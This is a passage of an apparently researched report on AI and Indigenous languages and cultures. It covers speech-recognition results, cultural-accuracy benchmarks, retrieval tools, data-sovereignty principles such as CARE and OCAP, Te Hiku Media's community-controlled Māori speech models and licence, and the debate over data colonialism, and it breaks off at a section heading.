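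A second model, Qwen3-8B, then translated the transcripts into English, with or without a dictionary of about 2,000 entries compiled by linguists. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the wording overlaps with a human translation.

| | No dictionary | With dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| No training on Wardaman | 1.97 | 2.83 |
| Trained on Wardaman | 6.12 | 12.40 |

GPT-5, a much more powerful model, scored 7.54 with the dictionary but no training, so a few hours of the right data helped more than general ability. When one speaker said, "I am coming and talking about the moon", an untrained model translated this as "I saw the moon going down". The trained one gave "I am here talking language, moon", which is less fluent but more accurate. A score of 12.40 is still low, and somebody who knows the language would have to correct the drafts.

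Further gains in accuracy require more data. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) tested this on Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The word error rate fell below 10 per cent with 200 hours of audio, but 1,400 hours only brought it down to 7 per cent. If each hour of audio took 50 hours to transcribe, 200 hours would take one expert about five years of full-time work. Some Indigenous languages have this much audio, though a language with two speakers never will. By 2017, 1,300 speakers had recorded 300 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language of New Zealand, for the tribal broadcaster Te Hiku Media.

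The amount of audio also predicts accuracy poorly. In *Automatic Speech Recognition Advancements for Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, Romero, Gómez-Canaval and Ivan G. (2024) trained models for five languages. Kotiria had the most audio but the highest error rate, with 37 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 12 per cent for Quechua. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) reports a word error rate of 37.5 per cent for Baniwa, an Amazonian language, after training on only half an hour of audio, though the test consisted of single words and short phrases. Training for longer on the same audio raised the rate to 40 per cent, probably because the model had begun to memorise its examples.

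### Right in a quiz, wrong in a story

If missing data also caused cultural errors, a model that described a custom wrongly should fail a direct question about it. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in India. Six models wrote 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages, from prompts about local markets, heroes, family customs and conflicts of values. Then 108 annotators from 71 regions each marked five stories set in a place they knew well.

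The annotators found misrepresentations in 88 per cent of the stories and in about one in five sentences. This count includes spelling mistakes and lapses of logic as well as cultural errors. Language errors were the most common kind outside English, while in English the most common were cultural inaccuracies, averaging 0.8 per story. In stories from an earlier stage of the study, stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sold chicken, which would violate religious custom, and a priest at a local temple was called Father Thomas.

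Bhagat and colleagues then turned the annotators' corrections into 1,683 questions. One story had wrongly placed a statue of the Manipuri hero Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, so a question asked where the statue stands. The models answered 77 per cent of the English questions correctly. They averaged 76 per cent on questions drawn from their own mistakes, so they could get most of those details right when asked.

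These percentages somewhat overstate what the models know. More than two-fifths of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so the models could have guessed some of the answers. A direct question also identifies the fact that matters, whereas a model writing a story has to notice for itself that it could get the statue's location wrong. Still, missing data can't be the main explanation for the errors in the English stories. A builder might do more good by having the model check each cultural detail in a draft with a direct question than by adding data.

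Missing data seems to explain part of the problem. Stories set in small towns typically contained one more misrepresentation than stories set in big cities, and accuracy on the questions fell to 60 per cent in Indian languages.

A low error count can also be misleading. Llama 3.3's stories had the fewest errors, 3.5 per story, but also the fewest dishes, clothes, customs and other culturally specific details, about 46 per story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories had 3.9 errors but 87 such details, and a much smaller share of them were wrong. A developer who only tried to reduce errors could succeed by leaving the culture out, which models already tend to do for Native American pupils.

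### Picking the answer and explaining it

The results were worse for the Igbo culture of southern Nigeria. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 296 questions, written from Igbo community sources, about kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. The models first chose one of four options, then explained the answer in a few sentences. An Igbo linguist marked the explanations for 59 of the questions.

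On those 59, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97 per cent of its choices and 26 per cent of its explanations fully correct. No other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5 per cent of the time.

Some of the wrong options were probably too easy to rule out. One proverb teaches people to share with the extended family before the nuclear family. A wrong option called for "equal individual portions" to promote "absolute egalitarianism", which a reader could reject as an unlikely lesson even without knowing the proverb. A school or agency that chose a model by its score on such a test would learn little about what the model would tell a pupil.

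For six of the eight models, the accuracy of the explanations did not differ significantly between English and Igbo, so translation was not the main difficulty. Gemini was an exception. Its average score for cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 out of 2 when everything was in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. This is some evidence that training on text in a people's own language can make a model more accurate about their culture, but it comes from a single model.

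The results for AfriqueQwen, a model trained specifically on African data, suggest that regional data alone is not enough. It chose the right option for 88 per cent of the full set of questions, but its explanations included invented social labels and wrong meanings for rituals. It scored no higher for cultural accuracy than similarly fluent models without that training.

One person did all the marking and gave every answer the same score for accuracy as for richness, so the two criteria evidently measured one thing. The models tested are also well behind current ones. The gap between formats is so large that a second person's marks would be unlikely to remove it, but newer models may have narrowed it.

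The two studies suggest different remedies. The models in the India study could often supply the right fact when asked, so they needed to make better use of what they had learned. Most of the models in the Igbo study needed better training data, because they couldn't explain the culture in any language.

Neither study is about Indigenous peoples as such. Igbo has roughly 30 million speakers, and most of the languages in the Indian study have more. The warning about multiple-choice tests should apply to any people, but the more hopeful finding, that the right facts are already in the model, is less likely to apply to a people with little published writing of their own. Training data includes the location of a famous statue many times, but may never include the meaning of a Wardaman place-name.

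### Consulting an approved collection

Retrieval gives a model material without training the model on it. The system divides a collection of documents into short passages. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The people who keep the collection can correct or remove a passage at any time, and the system can show the reader which passages it used.

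For each word in a transcript, a program looked up as many as three similar entries in the Wardaman dictionary and gave them to the translation model. This raised the untrained model's score by less than one point and the trained model's by more than six, so a model may gain more from a collection if it has learned to use it.

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with retrieval from an archive about the Hakka, a non-Indigenous minority in Taiwan. Retrieval clearly improved the models' answers to questions that required remembering, understanding or analysing facts about Hakka culture. But even with retrieval, all the models remained weak at creative tasks, such as designing a media project about the culture. The failures in the Indian stories were similar, and writing a lesson plan is also partly a creative task.

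Kumu Connect, a lesson planner for teachers in Hawaiian immersion schools, applies the idea to Indigenous materials. The Ulu Lahui Foundation, a Hawaiian-owned non-profit, says the planner combines commercial models, such as Gemini and GPT-4, with a community-curated dataset. A teacher chooses a grade, a computing standard and a language. The planner then suggests *moʻolelo*, proverbs and cultural practices, and explains how each relates to the computing concept. Ka Moamoa Lab's *Education* adds that teachers can edit the finished plan before saving it.

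The planner meets a real need, since one teacher said that she and her colleagues had taken about six weeks to build a set of Hawaiian-based lessons. *Kumu Connect*, the designers' account of the project, describes how they worked with 13 educators at one school for a year, drawing on observations, teachers' reflections and usability tests. These methods can show whether teachers find the planner useful, but not whether its lessons contain fewer cultural errors than ChatGPT's. Testing that would require giving both systems the same requests and having Hawaiian experts mark the lessons without knowing which system wrote them.

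How well retrieval works also depends on what the collection contains. Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, surveyed 15 educators at Hawaiian schools with immersion programmes and interviewed four. The *moʻolelo* they trusted came mostly from people in the community, and only a few Hawaiian-owned databases held any. One teacher on Maui used stories about the school's town that he learned from his wife, who grew up there. A search program can't find a story that exists only in her memory, and it might offer his class a well-known story from another island instead. Mhasakar and colleagues therefore recommend that tools sort their material by place and start with sources from near the school.

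A librarian in the study explained that Western cataloguing credits whoever wrote a story down, while a *moʻolelo* comes with an account of where it began and who passed it on. A collection could store that account with each passage, giving teachers on Oʻahu the genealogy of sources they asked for.

### Knowledge that protocol keeps back

Some gaps in the data are deliberate. Coto-Solano and colleagues note that a community may need to restrict a recording because of its subject or speaker. The Wardaman recordings include myths and songs tied to particular places. Software trained on ordinary conversation can transcribe a restricted song just as readily, and a transcript is much easier to search and copy than hours of unlabelled audio. Transcription therefore helps a community use its archive, but it also removes some of the protection the archive had because it was hard to use.

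A partial answer is to transcribe only the speech that helps people decide who may listen to a recording. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (2022) reports that less than a minute of training speech cut the word error rate on English speech from 36 to 19 per cent. When a restricted recording mixes English questions with answers in an Indigenous language, an authorised community member could read the English first and then decide who may work on the rest.

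A developer who treats every unanswered question as a gap to fill will overlook such restrictions, and a benchmark that penalizes a model for not answering encourages this.

Another problem is that outsiders wrote much of the material that outsiders can collect freely. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) assembled 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages in all, and built a program to find references to Indigenous knowledge in them. They organised the program around categories they had developed with Inuit partners. An expert who works closely with the communities checked a fifth of the names and terms that one part of the program had found, and accepted 95 per cent of that sample.

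This shows that a program can find where such documents mention Inuit knowledge, but not that the documents describe it well. Many of them come from a government programme on contaminants in traditional foods, so a model trained only on these documents might learn to associate Inuit food mainly with pollution. Azin and colleagues argue that more data alone will not give a model all the cultural knowledge it needs, because Indigenous knowledge exists in too few digital forms.

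The Inuit partners also wanted proper credit for their language, such as the name of the elder who coined a new term in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect. A model trained on a glossary that includes these names may still give the terms without them.

### Taking it back

A community that changes its mind can remove a document from a retrieval collection, and the system will stop using it, but removing a document from a training set doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training spreads each document's influence across billions of numbers that every other document has also shaped, so it can't be deleted from any single place. The builder can train a new model without the document, which is expensive, or try to suppress what the model learned, which is hard to verify. Neither changes the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

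According to Azin and colleagues, the Algonquian Dictionaries Project has strict rules against unauthorised data mining but once had to demand that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. Deletion would stop new users from downloading the data from those repositories, but it would not change any model already trained on it.

One weakness of retrieval is that, if the model belongs to a company, the system sends the retrieved passages to that company's computers with every question. The contract determines what the company may keep. A closed system avoids this transfer. Hawaiʻi's immersion schools have their own assessment programme, the only one in a Native language that the United States uses for federal accountability. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes the programme's trial of a language model that works from supplied documents inside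 a closed environment. The trial's aims included protecting the community's ownership of assessment data and its authority over the language.

### Joining or abstaining

*Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues, describes a "paradox of participation". A people who want AI to represent them have to supply data about their knowledge and way of life, and then they lose control of it. If they don't supply it, AI systems go on reproducing Western biases about them.

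For general-purpose models, the choice may be worse than this, because joining may not stop the errors. In the earlier example, 98 passages gave the settlers' version of an event and two gave the community's. Ten more from the community would raise its share from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent, but it would have to add 96 to match the settlers' version. Builders could give the community's passages extra weight, but that would be their decision. Unless they did, the community would have exposed its accounts and the model would still usually give the settlers' version.

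Indigenous peoples can't fully keep their cultures out of the data either, since outsiders have been publishing about them for centuries. One of the Hawaiian educators worried about AI misinterpreting the culture and then "becoming some kind of authority over it", which could happen whether or not Hawaiians contributed anything.

The dilemma is less severe for narrower systems. Coto-Solano and colleagues released their speech model under a licence that allows non-commercial use and leaves control with the Indigenous community. The model transcribes speech, so it can be useful without answering strangers' questions about the genealogies in its training recordings. Of the 15 educators in the Hawaiian survey, 12 were willing to use AI tools designed for immersion schools and the other three were unsure. Distrust of general chatbots therefore doesn't necessarily extend to tools built for a community's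 own purposes.

Many corrections don't require a community to give up anything new. Historians have already published accounts of Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, and a chatbot could use them today. But only people in the town can supply the story that a teacher on Maui learned from his wife, and they may have good reasons not to. If a company responds to both failures by asking Hawaiians for more data, it is asking them to fix the first failure when it could do that itself.

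## What changes when Indigenous communities control the data and the system?

Indigenous peoples can avoid part of this dilemma by building systems themselves. Many projects are called community-based, which can mean anything from one meeting with elders to full ownership. In *Vavanagi*, Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) classify them by who started the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who runs it from day to day, and who owns and controls the data. Their scale runs from level 1, where outsiders consult the community and do the rest themselves, to level 5, where the community does everything.

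A Google speech project for Aboriginal English, the varieties of English that many Aboriginal Australians speak, seems to give communities partial control. According to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), its safeguards include Indigenous staff who lead the recording in person, an Indigenous advisory committee, and a rule that Google does not own the recordings. These are real concessions, but the rule about recordings doesn't settle who owns software trained on them, and a company can overrule an advisory committee.

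### Four sets of rules

Indigenous organisations have written several sets of rules about who controls data. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are the best known internationally. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A researcher who follows the principles has to show that the people concerned gain from the use of their data, let them decide on that use, and judge possible harms by their values as well as the researcher's own.

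First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns the data about its members and controls every stage of collecting and using it. The First Nation can see the data no matter who holds it, and keeps it on its own premises or with an organisation it trusts. Possession matters because whoever runs the server can copy or delete the data, even if they agreed not to.

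The charter of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network in New Zealand, calls data a living *taonga*, or treasure. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, 2022) lists the charter's main aims, which are for Māori to assert their rights in data, safeguard it, insist on its quality and help govern the places that store it. The charter also aims for Māori to develop their own data infrastructure and digital businesses, so it is partly an economic plan.

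Free, prior and informed consent comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. A people must be able to agree or refuse without pressure, before the activity starts, and knowing what it involves. Article 31 of the declaration gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions. Article 11 calls on states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. To meet this standard of consent, the developer of a speech model would have to explain the model to a people before copying any recordings. Having each speaker tick a consent box would not be enough, because the right belongs to the people as a whole.

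If a First Nation's school wanted an early warning system like Wisconsin's, the nation would hold the attendance records under OCAP. It could decide that a day at a ceremony is not an absence and that success includes speaking the language. It could also decide not to use scores. But OCAP would not make the scores accurate, and a nation with 20 school leavers a year would have as much trouble with small numbers as any state agency. Nobody seems to have published results for a risk score that an Indigenous people designed and ran, so most of the evidence on control comes from language technology.

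### Three hundred hours in ten days

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, has the best-documented AI system under Indigenous control. It belongs to five Māori tribes and started as a radio station in 1990. In 2013, elders agreed that it should put its archive online, where the 84 per cent of tribal members who live outside the region could hear it. Te Hiku built its own website for this. Its staff object that uploading material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, which may include training models.

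The archive was hard to search without transcripts, and typing them took too long, so Te Hiku decided to train software to do it. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Lee's article on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, describes how Te Hiku collected the speech. Staff first explained the plan to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This didn't produce enough audio, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign. In 10 days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, totaling more than 300 hours of speech.

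Speakers read from a text, so each recording of about five seconds already had a transcript. An expert can take up to 50 hours to transcribe one hour of archive tape in Cook Islands Māori. At that rate, the campaign saved up to 15,000 hours of work.

Te Hiku's staff attribute their success in gathering data partly to the trust they had built with Māori communities. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that their training data had grown from about 400 hours to 5,000 by 2024. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in te reo Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Te Hiku's total includes some English, but the small broadcaster probably still gathered more Māori speech by asking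 permission than OpenAI did without asking. This approach may not work for a language with few speakers.

### A licence for guardians

Te Hiku holds these recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and doesn't consider itself their owner. It has to manage the data and any tools made from it according to Māori custom, respect the people the data came from, and return any benefit to them. It handles requests for access case by case and doesn't release the data openly.

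Te Hiku Media's staff write in the *Kaitiakitanga License* that colonisation has held back Māori people's ability to develop technology, and that by simply opening access "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Many programmers regard open release as generous, but free data is most useful to people who already have engineers and computers.

The licence only binds people who accept it in order to use the data or tools. If someone copied recordings without asking, Te Hiku would have to rely on ordinary copyright law, which has no concept of guardianship. TKRI (2024), a research institute at the University of Waikato, argues that intellectual property law needs reform for this reason. The licence's wording could also cause disputes, because a developer in California can't easily predict what Māori custom forbids.

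A New Zealand government innovation lab also uses the licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. The lab puts the conditions inside each image, report or video so that they don't get lost, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

Te Hiku must also accept conditions when it receives recordings. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists four for one set. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings, they must already have been broadcast without restrictions, and Te Hiku can't reuse them in ways the parties haven't agreed to. The fourth is a review of whether the tools now handle dialects and disused names better, which lets the providers see whether sharing the recordings helped.

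### The update that language experts held back

As the training data grew and Te Hiku moved to a newer type of model, the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The model still often lost text when a new person began to speak, so Leoni and colleagues then tried to fix this. An updated version did better at this and had a lower error rate overall, but the staff refused to release it.

In the Far North, native speakers of Māori often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions of the transcription model produced the standard spelling despite this pronunciation, but the update sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. The team suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English audio they had added to make the model bilingual, because an "h" sound in English is normally written as "h".

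An error rate can hide a fault like this because it counts every word equally. Suppose that a test contains 10,000 words, and that the update recovers 300 words lost between speakers but splits 60 others in two. Each split counts as two errors, one for the wrong word and one for the extra word. The change in errors is

−300 + (60 × 2) = −180

so the error rate falls by 1.8 points, even though the model has become worse at writing down the speech of the people who own it.

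The update also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense. The staff were willing to release the model with this fault, because either word gave a grammatical sentence, but they insisted on fixing the dialect fault. They did so by adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The version they released had an even lower error rate.

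The clearest example of what control changed is that Te Hiku's language specialists could stop a release that looked better by the usual measure, though this comes from the developers' own account. A large company could hire people to do the same, but Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, says global companies make their tools without any proficient Māori speakers (quoted in Scoop, 2024).

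### Accuracy against the large companies

According to Lee, Te Hiku's models transcribe Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and mixed Māori and English speech with 82 per cent accuracy. A progress report in *Data Science platform*, from the ministry that funds the work (MBIE), describes the early 2023 bilingual model as "at least 50% more accurate" than models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI.

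That phrase could mean two things. If it means the rival made twice as many errors as a model with 92 per cent accuracy, the rival's accuracy would be 84 per cent. If it means the model's accuracy was one and a half times the rival's, the rival's would be about 61 per cent.

Commercial models have improved since then. By late 2026, the voice company ElevenLabs advertised a word error rate for Māori of 3.1 per cent on FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test, and 5.5 per cent on another, Common Voice (ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*). Both are lower than the 10 per cent that Leoni and colleagues reported in 2024, but Te Hiku measured its rate on different recordings that its own specialists chose. Te Hiku's researchers have criticised tests such as FLEURS for linguistic errors and a limited vocabulary. Nobody seems to have published the obvious comparison, which would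 run both models on the same interviews with Far North elders.

Te Hiku may therefore have lost its lead in accuracy, or may soon lose it. That would weaken the claim that communities build better tools, but not the argument about authority, because a company could still decide what happens to an elder's recording even if its model transcribed every word correctly.

### Paid for until 2027

The New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for this work in 2019, as reported in Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The money comes from a $49 million fund that supports four research programmes between 2020 and 2027. Te Hiku's was the only one led by a Māori community rather than a university. Over seven years, the award averages less than $2 million a year.

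A 2018 grant from the Ka Hao Fund had paid for the project that produced the transcription service Kaituhi and the first synthetic Māori voice. With the 2019 award, Te Hiku launched a new synthetic voice and Rongo, an app that gives learners feedback on their pronunciation. Te Hiku trains its models on eight Nvidia chips in a building that its chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, calls "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling". In 2024, nine of the eleven people working on the data science project were Indigenous.

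In 2026, the network of 21 Māori tribal radio stations that Jones also chairs considered going to court over a possible loss of government money, according to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho’s vision for Māori news*. The Budget then set aside $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting, as $16 million of temporary funding was due to expire (Paewai, 2026, *$48m boost for Māori broadcasting*). None of this money was specifically for AI. The tribes control Te Hiku's data and models, but what the state funds after 2027 will strongly affect how much they can do with them.

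### Twelve thousand sentences for under $20

Communities can also control their data and systems without spending much. Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers, many of whom keep in touch through WhatsApp. Members of a group for people interested in the language wondered whether AI could speed up a long-running translation of the Bible. One of them, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build Vavanagi, a website where members translate English sentences into Hula.

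Olewale and colleagues report that 77 translators had produced 12,124 sentence pairs by early 2026, and that four reviewers approved 91 per cent of sentences at the first attempt. The technology had cost less than $20. Members who live in cities contribute to a fund for translators, so people who have moved away and rarely speak Hula can help to keep the language going. The fund pays translators, most of them in the villages, 0.10 kina per sentence, which would come to about 1,200 kina for the whole collection.

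Vavanagi's makers place it at level 5 on their own scale, but it doesn't have a trained model yet. The collection contains roughly 100,000 words, based on a median sentence length of eight words, and all of it is translated from English. A model could learn from it how to translate English into Hula, but very little about Hula history or custom. The makers would like to add oral histories, place names and songs later.

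Vavanagi also stores its data on Firebase, a Google cloud service. This could satisfy the CARE principles, since the community decides how to use the data. OCAP's possession requirement would be harder to meet because the records are on a company's computers. Te Hiku avoided this by running its own servers, at much greater cost.

Systems for education, such as the Kumu Connect lesson planner in Hawaiʻi, have even fewer reported results.

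### Borrowed models

Few communities can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most start with something a company made. Te Hiku uses Nvidia's open-source code to train on its own recordings, and the code contains no assumptions about Māori. But a model that a company has already trained retains whatever it learned from the company's data.

Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues (2024), in *Mai Ho`omāuna i ka `Ai*, used Whisper to transcribe Hawaiian. They trained a separate language model on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text and used it to rescore Whisper's possible transcripts, favoring those that read like Hawaiian over those that only match the sound. This reduced the word error rate by a small but significant amount. The language model can only choose among Whisper's possible transcripts, so it can't recover a word that none of them contains.

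Defaults inherited from the underlying model do limited damage in transcription, where there is a right answer. They matter more in a chatbot or lesson planner, which must select what to include and whose account to follow. A community could control every document in a retrieval collection and still get a lesson that compares the community's knowledge with "science", because that tendency comes from the model. Adding a small collection to the training data would also make little difference. Vavanagi's 100,000 words would be one ten-millionth of a trillion-word training set.

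Control over new recordings also doesn't extend to those that companies already have. After OpenAI released Whisper, Te Hiku's team asked in a post who had given the company Māori data and the right to make and release something derived from it (quoted in Willison, 2023, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*). In *Māori language governance & removal*, a thread on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, mmitchell asked for a new version of Whisper trained without any te reo Māori. Someone replied that the version under discussion was for English only and that the multilingual one was elsewhere.

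### Which rules can anyone enforce?

On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group that studies the use of data in government, held a meeting in New York on Indigenous data and AI. The discussion favoured data commons, in which a community decides together who may use its data and on what terms. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the meeting created no binding framework, and that a technology company took part alongside the communities that should set the terms.

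The same three organisations run an incubator for Indigenous-led projects. According to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, applications closed on 14 August 2026, and an international panel of Indigenous experts reviews them. Five or six teams get six months of workshops and mentoring to prepare their projects for funding, then present their proposals to possible funders. They will still have to find someone to pay for the projects.

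No government or school system seems to have a binding rule specifically for Indigenous knowledge in AI. Tukaki (2026) reports in *AI ON OUR TERMS* that New Zealand's Labour Party promised an Office of AI and protections for creators before the 2026 election. Contracts are a more immediate option. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* offers Māori communities a contract under which maps and cultural knowledge remain their exclusive property.

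| Measure | Whom it binds | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| CARE principles and Te Mana Raraunga's charter | Organisations that adopt them | Only if a contract, law or funding condition includes them |
| OCAP | Anyone who signs an agreement with a First Nation that includes it | Yes, under that agreement |
| UN Declaration, including consent | States, as a political commitment | Not by itself, but national law can give it force |
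| Te Hiku's licence | Users who accept it | In principle, against those users |
| Far North District Council's template | Parties who sign it | Yes, once signed |
| UNESCO, Microsoft and GovLab meeting and incubator | Nobody outside the programme | No |
| Labour's AI policy | Nobody, unless it becomes law | No |

Nearly all the enforceable measures are agreements, which bind only the people who chose to sign them. A company can collect web pages without signing one. International law gives more protection to traditional knowledge about plants than to stories. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, binds its member states and covers consent to the use of traditional knowledge associated with those resources. It does not cover a recording of an elder telling an unrelated story.

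General laws can help, as Jeffrey Ewert's case showed. The law he relied on requires Canada's prison service to keep accurate information, which gives Indigenous prisoners a claim to tools that work but no say in designing them.

### Who may speak for a language?

Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but many other Māori speak te reo, and thousands of people contributed recordings. Its staff held back an update that mangled the Far North's dialect. Some southern speakers say "k" where others say "ng", and an update could mangle their dialect instead. Te Hiku includes speakers from different tribes when a tool needs a range of voices, so its staff might well notice the fault. But southern tribes don't own Te Hiku and couldn't make it delay the release.

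Māori experts also disagree about the rules. The Māori technology writer Karaitiana Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have mostly ignored traditional Māori models of property and relied on Eurocentric ideas and on licences that contradict Māori sovereignty. He proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. The council's template treats data as exclusive property, while Te Hiku's licence rejects ownership in favour of guardianship, so a developer who wanted to follow Māori rules would first have to find out whose rules apply.

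In the Hula project, the administrators of the WhatsApp group became the reviewers. This gave the website a structure that members already accepted, but it leaves out Hula speakers who don't use WhatsApp. The makers added voice recording partly for elders, many of whom are not used to writing the language.

One answer is to make decisions in smaller groups. The Māori technologist Amber Craig is working with Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre in the Wairarapa region, on how to get back data others have taken about its land and water and store it on the community's own land. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that Craig's approach builds on a knowledge strategy at the level of the *hapū*, or subtribe. This suits data about a particular river, since it is clearer whom the river concerns. It is less suited to a language, because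 no subtribe could supply thousands of hours of speech by itself or decide for the language's other speakers.

Disagreement of this kind is a good reason for communities to settle who decides before they sign a contract, because otherwise a developer could seek a signature from whoever is most willing to give one. It is a weak reason to leave the decision to a company. Citizens of every country disagree about who should govern them, and that does not give outsiders the right to govern.

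### Too few engineers

Ole-Henrik Bjørkmo Lifjell, of the Sámi Parliament's governing council, said in IGF's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025) that large companies may not see Indigenous languages as profitable markets. The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia. A Sámi speaker told a United Nations meeting that their own AI laboratory, at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences, has developed important tools despite limited funding. The speaker asked for more support for such centres and for a part in Norway's national AI programme. National funding would help, but it would probably bring some of the state's priorities.

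Staff shortages may be harder to fix than a lack of computers. Te Hiku's release meetings involve three or four engineers and two or three language specialists, so a few resignations could stop the work. MIT Solve's *Oyate Data* describes a programme that trains Native American students in data science. The programme's first group of students built a website to collect data for language preservation.

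Olewale and colleagues think AI coding tools can help because they let someone who knows the community do work that would otherwise require a professional developer. The community then depends less on outside experts but more on the companies that sell the tools. Mahelona similarly regards Nvidia's open-source software as immensely valuable for preserving te reo Māori. He considers using a company's tools compatible with sovereignty as long as the community keeps the recordings and makes the decisions.

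Indigenous peoples can also share expertise. Mahelona is a Native Hawaiian who works for five Māori tribes, and Te Hiku's models have encouraged similar projects among Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk people of Canada. These communities can reuse Te Hiku's methods, but each will have to persuade its own elders to be recorded.

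## Is the problem colonial, or a lack of data and effort?

Te Hiku's licence describes open access to Māori data as a way of being colonised, and many other Indigenous critics of AI use the same word. Engineers more often describe the failures as gaps that better data and more work will fill. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can fill a gap by itself, but it needs Indigenous communities' permission to use their data.

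### The colonial argument in its own terms

Data colonialism is the thesis that taking data without consent for others' profit continues, or closely resembles, the colonial taking of land and resources. The media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2018) gave the thesis its best-known form in *Data colonialism*. They argue that companies record what people do, turn the records into property and profit from them, and that people consent only formally.

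Couldry and Mejias compare clicking to accept a website's terms to the *Requerimiento*, a proclamation that Spanish conquerors read aloud in the Americas to Indigenous people who didn't understand a word of it. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. Critics of "surveillance capitalism" also object to profit from personal data, but Couldry and Mejias (2022) say their thesis differs because it places the practice within colonialism's centuries-old relationship with capitalism.

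That thesis covers nearly everyone with a phone. A more specific argument comes from Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. They separate colonialism, meaning the seizure of territory, the exploitation of labour and direct control of a society, from *coloniality*, the patterns of power that outlast it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

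1. Colonial rule created unequal relations between peoples, and many of these outlasted it.
2. These relations still affect who supplies data and cheap labour, who makes the rules and whose knowledge counts.
3. AI companies build on them, mostly without noticing.
4. AI systems will therefore tend to continue the inequality unless builders change the relations as well as the outputs.

Much of the support for the second premise comes from cases. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. It intended to use them later in Britain and the United States. Mohamed and colleagues also cite New Zealand's child-welfare algorithms, which they say initially targeted Māori. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data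 flows because they thought it ignored their interests. These cases show that the pattern exists, but not how much of AI's failure it explains, because Mohamed and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

The third main text, *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020), collects essays, design guidelines, fiction and poetry by Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers. It grew out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. The guidelines endorse Indigenous data sovereignty and describe all technical systems as cultural systems. They also describe Indigenous knowledge as often relational, meaning that it depends on ties between particular people, places and other beings.

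Taken together, these texts accuse AI companies of taking without consent, deciding without authority, and forcing relational knowledge into a form that destroys it.

### Data as nobody's land

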